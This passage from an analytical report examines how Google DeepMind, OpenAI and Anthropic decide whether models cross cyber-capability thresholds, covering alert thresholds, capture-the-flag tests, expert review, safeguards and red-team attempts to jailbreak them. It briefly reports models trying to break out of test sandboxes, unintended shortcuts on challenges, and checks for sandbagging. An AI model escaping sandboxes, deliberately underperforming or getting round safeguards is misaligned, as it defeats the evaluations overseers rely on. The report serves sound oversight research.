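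Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is useful as an early warning. They agree that their framework is incomplete, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is a good reason for a researcher to study one ability before another, but it is less helpful to a developer, because a developer has to choose its safeguards before attackers have had a chance to adopt the new model.

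Many people who consider the tests unrealistic don't find this reassuring. David Slater, whose firm had dismissed public benchmarks as useless, wanted tests that run longer attacks in environments resembling real systems and record what each attack costs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* recommends longer scenarios and harder individual tasks.

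Mowshowitz thinks a developer should either use a harder test or assume the model has the capability. This seems right when the developer already knows what its test lacks, because the developer can add the missing feature and see whether the model copes. Until it runs that test, it has no result showing that the model would fail.

Realistic tests are difficult to build and run. Slater told Axios that models were getting better at trying to break out of isolated test environments, which makes it harder to test them there. Long tests are also expensive, since AISI estimates that a task that would take a skilled person a week requires billions of tokens. If a developer can't finish a realistic test before a planned release, it has to delay the release or apply the safeguards that would be required if the model had passed.

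## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the review that follows

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had a harder test ready before its models had fully saturated the old one. In November 2025, its model Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the older set, but none of the 13 in a newer set that simulates whole attacks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had passed an alert threshold but was still below the capability threshold.

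### How the two thresholds work

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. At such a level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's rules, describes the process:

1. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the level. The alert can draw on test scores, expert assessments and other information.
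2. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to the level. Later versions get another full assessment only if they are so much more capable that the earlier conclusion might no longer hold.
3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google reviews how close it is to the level and what risk it poses, with help from internal and outside experts as needed.
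4. Google then makes a response plan. This usually means more safeguards, but if the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold instead.

Google sets the alert threshold below the level itself because a model might otherwise improve enough between assessments to reach the level before Google next checks. A model can therefore pass the alert threshold and still be below the level.

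If Google finds in the review after an alert that a model has reached no level, it deems the risk acceptable. If the model has reached the cyber level, Google has to write a safety case, and an internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk before a general release. If Google concludes that it "cannot rule out" that the model is at the level, it can apply safeguards accordingly. Google can still place a model below the level after an alert, whereas OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High once the model had passed its canary thresholds.

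A model reaches the cyber level used for Gemini 3 Pro when it "provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means help beyond what attackers would have without generative AI. Version 3.1 kept this wording and, unlike OpenAI's framework, does not define "severe" with a number.

Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier in 2025, before it adopted version 3 of the framework that September. Google said that under the new version it assesses expected real-world harm more directly, instead of looking mainly at a model's capability in isolation. The alerts for the two models were therefore based on somewhat different methods.

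### From the cost of an attack to a set of challenges

Google's cyber tests build on *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), which looks for the stages of an attack that AI could make much cheaper. To apply the idea, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. It divided each into seven stages:

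- reconnaissance,
- weaponization, or preparing the tools,
- delivery,
- exploitation,
- installation,
- command and control, and
- actions on objectives, such as stealing data.

For each attack, one or two experts estimated what each stage had cost, and Google estimated how much of that stage AI might foreseeably automate. If stage i costs cᵢ and a model saves a share aᵢ of that cost, the attack with the model's help costs the sum of cᵢ(1 − aᵢ) over all seven stages.

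Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $300,000 to prepare the tools. A model that does 90% of the tool preparation and nothing else lowers the total to $730,000, so the same budget pays for about 1.4 times as many attacks. A model that halves the cost of every stage lowers the total to $500,000, so the same budget pays for twice as many. Automating most of one stage may therefore matter less than helping modestly with all of them, unless most attackers can't get past that stage however much they spend.

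Google then identified four skills that a representative set of attacks would require: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack. With an outside company, it built 50 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges to test these skills, 12 of which it classed as hard. Each challenge isolates a bottleneck task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote new challenges instead of reusing public ones, so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

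Google expected these challenges to become too easy for models, so it had the same company build a second set. A challenge in the new set might require a model to scout the target, exploit a vulnerability, map the network and then exploit a second vulnerability. The set covers all seven kinds of attack chain that Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed.

### The Gemini results

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 12 of the 50 older challenges and none of the hard ones. The later models did much better.

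| Model | Older hard challenges | Newer end-to-end challenges | Alert threshold | Cyber level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 of 12 | No result reported | Reached by 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | No result reported | No result reported | Reached | Not reached |

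The jump from six to eleven may not be due to the model alone, because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search, and let it take more than the 40 steps that earlier models had in each attempt. More attempts can't explain its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google gave the newer model 75 attempts at each challenge and the older one 100. Google accepted that the results were not strictly comparable but argued that measuring the newest model accurately was more important, which is the right priority for a safety decision.

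Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut in two of the eleven challenges it solved. Google's experts read the records of those attempts and judged that the model could probably have solved both challenges as intended, and that the shortcuts made them only slightly easier. Google counted both as solved, to be cautious. Without them, the score would have been nine of twelve, still well above that of the Gemini 2.5 models.

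A challenge counts as solved if one attempt succeeds. As on OpenAI's cyber range, a high score therefore doesn't mean that the model was reliable. But a rare success may be enough for an attacker. If each attempt cost $10 and one in fifty worked, a success would cost $500 on average, which is probably much less than an expert would charge for the same work.

### What the failures on the newer set show

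Google's main stated reason for placing Gemini 3 Pro below the level was that the model solved none of the 13 newer challenges. This failure gives Google a better inability argument than OpenAI could make with a saturated test.

The strength of the evidence depends partly on the number of attempts. If the model had 75 attempts at each newer challenge, as it did at the older ones, its true success rate on any one of them was probably below 4%. But there were only 13 challenges. If they were a random sample of similar attacks, the model might still be able to solve up to about a fifth of such attacks.

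Google also checked whether failures were genuine. It reviewed samples of the test records for broken environments, faulty tools and other problems, and ran automated checks for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly to avoid being classed as dangerous. In other tests, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes identified its environment as artificial, but Google found no case of sandbagging. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but struggled with hard ones, which fits the verdict.

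Failing these challenges is weak evidence that a model is below the level. Google measures risk by how much a model reduces the resources an attacker needs, and a model that completes three of a challenge's four parts may still save an attacker most of the work. Google described "full or partial automation" of the key skills as the way AI reduces those resources. Gemini 3 Pro had nearly reached the maximum score on the older challenges, which test those skills one at a time.

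Google could answer that its experts considered both sets of results together with the cost estimates, and that most attackers lack the expertise they would still need. It may be right. The verdict would be easy to accept if Gemini 3 Pro usually failed at the start of each attack, since it would then give an attacker very little help, but doubtful if it usually failed at the last stage. Google reported only that the model solved no challenge end to end, which doesn't show where it failed.

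### When the alert stays on

An alert threshold is most informative when a model first passes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 2025, and after that the alert could not distinguish a model that solved six hard challenges from one that solved eleven. Google DeepMind then had to rely entirely on the review to judge whether a model was below the risk threshold.

The review limits how many models at the level the whole process can identify. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models at the level set off the alert and that the review correctly recognizes 70% of those. Google would then identify about 67% of the models at the level, and even a perfect alert would raise this only to 70%. Using two stages lets a quick test clear the weak models so that experts can study the strong ones, but this advantage disappears once every leading model sets off the alert.

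In the April 2026 framework, Google described alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the levels, and wrote that crossing one means a model may reach the level in the foreseeable future. By then, at least four Gemini models had crossed the cyber alert threshold without, in Google's judgment, reaching the level. It is unclear from the alert alone whether the threshold was set well before the level, or was in the right place and the latest models were close to the level.

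Google can move an alert that has become uninformative, and its framework also allows more frequent testing if progress is fast. Moving the alert is sensible when the review shows that the model is still well below the risk threshold. If the review is wrong, however, moving the alert may lead to less scrutiny of the next model.

Something similar happened with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert for these, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the level too. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. Google then revised its framework, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert. Google attributed this to the new version being better calibrated to real-world harm. It kept the safeguards anyway, which limits the damage if the recalibration was a mistake.

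Google also kept cybersecurity safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. The practical difference between "alert reached" and "level reached" is therefore smaller than it looks. However, Google does not have to make a safety case, arguing that the safeguards are good enough, for a model below the level.

The gap between the thresholds protects against surprise only if it is larger than the improvement from one model to the next. A score of zero on long attacks is weak evidence that the gap is large enough, because OpenAI's models solved none of Irregular's long scenarios in February 2026 and five of eleven in March.

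### How much of the review is public

Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the newer challenges in a few sentences and calls the results "preliminary". Google hoped to publish more details later. It did not report how far the model got in each attack, the step limit, or what score on the newer challenges would have placed the model at the level. It also left out the experts' cost estimates, which connect the scores to the definition of the level.

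Publishing the average number of stages completed would help outsiders judge the verdict and would reveal little to attackers. There is good reason to keep the challenges themselves secret, since future models could learn the solutions, but that reason doesn't apply to the average.

Earlier criticism of Google was about missing or late documents. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, although Google had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. A spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later, there was still no card. Google had published one by 9 May, but its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) deferred the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

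That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers had disclosed. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated the level of detail "moderate" in Google's account of its biological and chemical tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and "high" in Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus.

Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro. A review on Mowshowitz's blog credited the company with publishing a model card and safety results at release. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google as saying that the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached the cyber alert threshold, "as with Gemini 3 Pro", but not the uplift required for the level. The blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* objected that Google had run its safety tests but given readers only a quick summary.

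A short summary is easier to defend for an update than for a new generation, but Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier safety* promises "the full results" in the company's safety reports. In July 2026, five months after the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only report on the page was for Gemini 3 Pro.

The framework doesn't require Google to publish the review that follows an alert. Google aims to inform governments when a model has reached a level and poses a serious risk that safeguards haven't dealt with. The framework doesn't call for this disclosure when Google concludes that a model is below the level, although outsiders most need to check that kind of conclusion.

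In October 2026, Google published a much longer report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its cybersecurity assessment runs to seven pages, compared with fewer than three for Gemini 3 Pro, and has separate parts on threat models, the assessment against the level, elicitation and independent testing. Google covers its tests of the cyber safeguards elsewhere in the report.

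## Expert judgment where the tests no longer decide

When a Gemini model passes Google's alert threshold, experts have to work out how close it is to the capability level. Other developers need experts to make a similar judgment once their tests saturate. The experts try the model on problems they know well, read records of its attempts, compare it with earlier models and consider what outside testers found. A committee or a senior executive then decides.

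### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) weighs "the totality of the evidence" and recommends a verdict to the company's leadership. This is sensible because no single test covers every way to cause severe harm. A committee can also consider things a score doesn't show, such as a failure caused by a broken tool. When SAG agreed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High, it also asked for harder tests.

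Outsiders can't tell from the word "totality" how much weight SAG gave each piece of evidence. Even if a verdict depended mainly on one finding, they don't know which one to check or what would have changed SAG's decision.

A committee can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose its members think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, then see three reassuring findings, each three times as likely if the model lacks the capability. If the findings are independent, the chance falls to under 2%. But if all three come from testers using the same tools, they may count for little more than one finding, which would leave the chance at about 12%.

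A single recommendation also hides disagreement. A group that splits five to four and a unanimous group can both conclude that a model is below Critical, but the first group's conclusion deserves much less confidence.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing threshold

Anthropic relied on judgment more openly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reports that the model had saturated all of the company's cyber tests. The model solved about 100% of the tasks Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, with 30 attempts at each. With one attempt it averaged 93%, compared with 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 66% in one attempt.

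Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use Cybench or CyberGym to track progress. That was clearly true of Cybench but not of CyberGym, since a model that scores 66% still has plenty of room to improve. By July, the best models were scoring close to the maximum on CyberGym, so the benchmark could still measure progress after February.

Anthropic's experts also saw signs of progress that the scores did not capture. In internal testing, Opus 4.6 showed signs of abilities they had expected to appear only later. It was noticeably better than Opus 4.5 at a variety of tasks in the company's red teaming, though it failed many of the hardest ones. It also solved all five of Anthropic's network challenges. The company treats these challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk and considers "any success" on them significant.

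None of this could lead to a below-threshold verdict, because Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no formal threshold for cybersecurity. For dangers that did have thresholds, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticized the report, and the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next thresholds for automating AI research or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

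Anthropic decided only which safeguards to add against hacking with Opus 4.6, so the model doesn't belong on a list of those that a developer placed below a cyber threshold. The company introduced faster detection of misuse and warned that it might start blocking malicious traffic in real time, although this could interfere with legitimate security research.

One advantage of having no threshold is that a developer has no reason to argue that a model falls just short of it. But it also means no test result obliges the developer to act. Anthropic said it was watching for two dangers, unskilled groups attacking on a larger scale and poorly resourced states operating like the most advanced hackers. It did not name a result that would show either had arrived.

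Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software that tested the model and to analyze the results. Anthropic didn't think this had created a significant risk, because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. Even so, experts are less independent than they appear when they depend on a model to prepare the evidence about it.

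### From inability to safeguards

In its next major cyber decision, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and limited it to vetted partners through a program called Project Glasswing. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of the model's system card, reports that the model saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks and could find zero-days and build working exploits with little human direction.

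*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for this. The company was most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into complete attacks, which it had noticed in internal testing. Expert judgment therefore led to more caution here than a saturated score would have required.

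Two months later, Anthropic released a model of this class to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's abilities to cause serious damage. It argued that the safeguards would prevent this misuse, not that the model lacked the abilities.

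| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Main protection against cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | General public | Monitoring and, if needed, blocking |
| April | Mythos Preview | Vetted partners | Restricted access |
| June | Fable 5 | General public | Automatic blocking, with a weaker model answering instead |
| June | Mythos 5 | Selected defenders and infrastructure providers | Restricted access |
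| July | Opus 5 | General public | Blocking similar to Fable 5's, but less strict |
| November | Fable 5.2 | General public | Automatic blocking, with a weaker model answering instead |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved organizations | Restricted access |

With this kind of argument, experts have to judge how well the safeguards work, and they can be wrong about that too. Within a month of the launch, someone had found a way around the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, which led the United States to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

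Whether a 99% block rate is enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower if Anthropic noticed the repeated attempts and closed the account, or if the filter blocked every version of a given request. A developer that relies on safeguards therefore needs evidence of how they handle repeated attempts, as well as a block rate.

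### What the comparison with Mythos 5 shows

Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. By then Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because it was saturated, and used harder tests on which models could still be compared. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model's cyber abilities stronger than those of Opus 4.8 but weaker than those of Mythos 5. The table gives results with the safeguards turned off.

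| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw found in open-source software (share of about 830 targets) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for the same targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Complete exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser (share of 250 attempts) | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench (average on nine scenarios) | 24.4% | 33.7% | About 47% |

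Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. How much this difference matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. On the Firefox test, a model that succeeds in 52% of attempts would succeed at least once in three attempts about 89% of the time, if the attempts were independent and equally difficult. Mythos 5 succeeded about that often in a single attempt. On the open-source software, where the models had to find the flaws themselves, three attempts might not close the gap.

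The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked the models differently. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and found that they performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed one range, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. On another, Doing Life, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model AISI had tested, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.

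Both assessments can be right. AISI's ranges rely on common weaknesses, so a model can do well on them without being very good at developing new exploits. Opus 5 therefore seems less dangerous than Mythos 5 to well-protected software and about equally dangerous to small, poorly protected networks. Anthropic's overall ranking makes sense if exploit development is the main concern, as it was with Mythos Preview. Someone more worried about many simple attacks could reasonably see little difference between the models.

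Being somewhat weaker than Mythos 5 also doesn't make Opus 5 safe, because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to offer to everyone without strong safeguards. Anthropic accepted this point and gave Opus 5 safeguards much like Fable 5's.

### No deliberate cyber training

Anthropic also said it had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Any skill the model had at them probably came from general improvements. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thought the model was weaker at attacks than Mythos 5 partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training.

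This may well explain the gap, but it adds little to the case that the model is safe. How a developer trained a model helps predict what it can do before testing, but test results matter more once the developer has them. Opus 5 built 99 complete exploits on a test where Opus 4.8 built two, apparently without any training aimed at hacking.

A lack of cyber training might even be a concern if someone stole the model, because training it on hacking could then improve it more than if it had already had such training. Customers can't train a model this way while it stays on Anthropic's computers, so the concern is mainly about theft.

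The claim is more useful as a forecast. If general improvements alone can raise hacking ability this much, a developer can't expect to keep a model below a cyber threshold just by leaving hacking out of its training.

### Deciding what to block

Anthropic had to decide which of Opus 5's abilities to make available. Unlike the original Fable 5, Opus 5 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks people from looking for them in compiled programs, as they would if they didn't have the source code. A monitor examines activity inside the model during each conversation and flags suspicious cases, and a second AI model helps decide whether to block them.

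Anthropic reasoned that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This argument is good for software that a company keeps private but weaker for open-source software, because anyone can read the code, and Opus 5 had found flaws in nearly 80% of the open-source targets in Anthropic's own test. The decision therefore relies on finding flaws being much less harmful than exploiting them, and on the safeguards stopping users from exploiting the flaws they find.

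Anthropic asked three outside companies to try to defeat those safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to transfer easily to other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan completed none in 150 attempts per task. These results are encouraging, but the attackers of a widely available model have far more time in total than these testers spent.

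In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated their cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Anthropic also increased its protection, choosing a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 and accepting that this would block some harmless work.

Two months later, Anthropic again based the general release of Fable on strong safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considered its safeguards equally robust.

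Those two claims are compatible only if many of the requests blocked earlier were harmless. If users made the same requests as before and Fable 5.2 still blocked every harmful one that Fable 5.1 had blocked, then at most 40% of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were harmful. This is plausible, since Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5.1's filters overcautious. To check it, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests each version blocked and missed.

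### The critics

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman argued that companies rarely explain why strong test results indicate that a model is safe, or what result would change their verdict.

This objection applies to most of the judgments described above. SAG's "totality of the evidence" doesn't include a result that would have led to the opposite conclusion. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic avoided half of the problem because it didn't argue that strong hacking results meant the model was safe, but it didn't explain what result would have kept the model from release.

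Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the Opus 4.6 decision, arguing that Anthropic's formal process had given way to impressions, although he agreed with releasing the model. The best support for his complaint comes from tests of AI research rather than hacking. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached the next threshold if it scored below 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61.

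Anthropic then ruled the capability out mainly from "qualitative impressions" and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon afterward, though some thought it might already come close with powerful enough tools. Their views were evidence because they knew the job well and had used the model. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and 16 colleagues who use the same tools are likely to miss the same things.

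Mowshowitz (2026) thought little had changed by November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he called Anthropic's assessments under its policy "a function of vibes", though he said they led to good decisions most of the time. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biology threshold but wanted to know how high a score would have triggered it.

A correct decision doesn't show that the process behind it was good. If most new models are safe to release, a company that released everything would usually be right. The process matters most for the rare unsafe model, and a record of correct releases provides little evidence about how the company would handle one.

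### What experts can reasonably answer

Experts can see details that scores omit, such as whether a model failed at the start of an attack or just before the end, and whether a person could easily have fixed its mistake. Anthropic's experts also used this kind of evidence to argue for more protection with both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so expert judgment has not served only to clear models that have passed their tests.

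Developers also have good reasons to keep some details private. Test solutions have to stay secret, and publishing some findings would help attackers. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Opus 4.6, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, which attackers could have used if they had been published before the software's makers fixed them.

These reasons don't cover everything the critics asked for. A developer could disclose how many serious flaws a model found, or how many it would have to find before the developer restricted access, without describing any of the flaws. It could also explain which evidence it considered most important.

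Stein-Perlman also doubted how much evaluations of dangerous capabilities matter. Anthropic's recent decisions give some support to that doubt. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 card that once the necessary safeguards are in place, "precisely determining whether the threshold has been crossed is less consequential". A more accurate evaluation makes little difference if the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever the result.

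But developers still must decide how strong the safeguards should be and who may use a model without them. Anthropic used its assessment of Opus 5 to allow something that the original Fable 5 had blocked. An error in that assessment could have given the public a more dangerous ability than Anthropic intended.

### Making a judgment checkable

The easiest improvement is for experts to write down, before testing, which findings would lead them to restrict a model and which would reassure them. For example, because Anthropic had set and published a threshold score of 0.6 for research tasks, anyone could see that the test no longer supported the verdict and that the company was relying on something else.

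Forecasts would show how good the experts' judgment is. Anthropic's experts were surprised by some of what Opus 4.6 could do, which means they had expected slower progress. If they had written down a probability and a date for each ability, outsiders could see how wrong they were.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who gave a 5% chance to something that then happened would score 0.90, and one who gave it 40% would score 0.36.

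Developers issue too few verdicts to show on their own whether their experts' confidence is justified. Suppose a committee is 95% confident in each of ten independent "below" verdicts. Even if that confidence is exactly right, two or more of the verdicts will be wrong about 9% of the time, so two errors would suggest overconfidence but not prove it. Asking the experts to forecast smaller events as well, such as how many long scenarios the next model will solve, would give developers more results to check.

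Anthropic already does part of this for the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument into eight claims and attaches phrases such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" to many of them, so readers can see which claims the company is less sure of. If the company gave numbers instead, readers could also check later whether it had been overconfident.

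A developer should also record dissent. Anthropic has a separate team criticize its capability reports, and in its assessment of AI research capability it disclosed that some employees thought Opus 4.6 could come close to the threshold with better tools. Readers therefore know to watch for improvements in those tools. In a cyber verdict, a developer could similarly state which expert disagreed, about what, and what evidence would settle the disagreement.

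People outside the company can check all this only with access to more than the published documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. A review like that can show that an explanation is missing, but not whether the experts judged the model correctly.

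| Reviewer | Model | What it had | What it assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Opus 4.6 | The model, for one week | Hacking, alone and with human experts |
| AISI | Opus 5 | Early versions of the model | Attacks on simulated networks |
| METR | Mythos 5.1 | The model for 10 business days, 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and a staff interview | AI research ability |

The independent evaluator METR (2026) had the broadest access of the three, but it judged AI research rather than hacking. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This arrangement lets a company correct errors and protect secrets, but it also gives the company some influence over the wording.

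Outsiders can also challenge a developer's decision with new evidence. METR later used internal data to estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz cited this estimate when he disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the research threshold.

AISI's work on Opus 5 was probably the closest thing to such a review of a cyber judgment in 2026. Anthropic let the institute choose its own tests and printed its findings word for word, including that Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 on the ranges, so readers could see where the institute and the company differed. But AISI tested the model and didn't assess whether Anthropic had chosen the right safeguards.

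With Opus 4.6, Anthropic went a little further and promised CAISI and AISI a "minimally redacted" copy of its internal capabilities report. The two institutes had not yet received it when Anthropic published the system card, and by then the company had already decided to release the model. If they had received it earlier, they could have challenged the reasoning while the decision could still be changed.

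## Ruling out the top level by testing models on real software

Experts can be more confident that a model is below a threshold if it has failed a relevant test. In April 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below the Critical threshold, even though the model had passed 93% of the scenarios on the company's cyber range. The main reason was that, in tests on real, well-protected software, the model had not turned flaws into complete exploits. OpenAI gave much the same reason for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and by then it no longer listed the range among its tests.

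Tests on real software give much more direct evidence of whether a model meets the Critical threshold. One way to meet it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, and in these tests the model tries to do that on some of them.

### How VulnLMP works

VulnLMP is the most open-ended of OpenAI's internal cyber tests. The model gets the source code of widely used programs, including web browsers, along with software that lets it follow many lines of investigation at once for days. It must decide which parts of a large program deserve attention, build its own tools to study them, and recognize when a promising result leads nowhere. Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges hardly test these skills, because their designers have already chosen a solvable problem.

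Testers also need to decide what counts as success. Many crashes are useless to an attacker, so OpenAI treats a crash only as a lead. To get more credit, the model has to produce a reproducible result, and a checking system outside the model's control has to confirm that the result affects security. These requirements guard against exaggeration and cheating.

A primitive is an intermediate result between a crash and a complete exploit. It gives an attacker some control over a program, such as the ability to change part of its memory, but the attacker still has to turn that control into a working attack.

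### The same bottleneck in April and July

OpenAI described the two models' results in nearly identical words. Both kept up research for several days, and in their best runs both obtained primitives in hardened programs. Neither independently produced a complete exploit. OpenAI said the main bottleneck for both was judgment in developing exploits. The models had trouble deciding which leads deserved a lot of effort, turning crashes into primitives, and ruling out bugs that could only crash a program.

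In July, however, OpenAI added that Sol needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 to identify promising leads and dead ends. Sol had also obtained a primitive from a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. OpenAI had named these abilities as the bottleneck. The limit that supported the verdict was therefore weakening, but OpenAI's conclusions showed no movement toward Critical in 11 weeks.

A verdict of "no complete exploit" is the same for a model that never gets past a crash and for one that fails at the last step. OpenAI could have shown progress between those two points by reporting how many leads each model turned into exploit primitives.

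OpenAI also did not make clear how much help the models had. It wrote that the models worked in campaigns that were "supervised and redirected over time", but did not say whether people or software redirected them. If people did, the models failed even with human help, which is stronger evidence that they could not do the task than failing without it would be.

### "In standard configurations"

OpenAI concluded in July that Sol could not produce "functional critical severity exploits" in any of the tested programs "in standard configurations", which presumably means with their usual settings and protections. This condition is sensible because an exploit that works only with the defenses turned off threatens few users.

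OpenAI's sentence about standard configurations leaves open whether Sol had built a complete exploit against a less protected version. OpenAI's next model, Astra, took 29 hours to build its first complete browser exploit, which worked against a version that lacked some of the released product's protections. Astra adapted it to the official release in another 12 hours. If Sol had built a similar exploit against a less protected version, OpenAI's sentence would still have been true, but Sol might have been only hours away from crossing the threshold.

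### Extending the verdict to Terra and Luna

OpenAI reported VulnLMP results for Sol but not for Terra and Luna, the two smaller GPT-5.6 models. It reasoned that Sol's failure ruled out Critical for them too, because they were less capable on proxy tests such as the CTF challenges.

This inference is reasonable because the three models belong to one family and ranked in the same order on ExploitGym, a separate test of exploit development. If Sol lacked the judgment to finish an exploit, a weaker model in the family probably did too.

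The inference is less secure for an attacker with a fixed budget, because cheaper models allow more attempts. Suppose, using invented figures, that Sol succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts and Luna in 0.5%, at a tenth of the price. Ten attempts with Sol would give an 18% chance of at least one success. The same money would buy 100 attempts with Luna, which would give a 39% chance. More attempts wouldn't help if Luna had no chance of succeeding, but a lower score per attempt doesn't by itself make a cheap model less dangerous. OpenAI could have checked by running VulnLMP on Luna with the same budget in dollars.

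### The missing numbers

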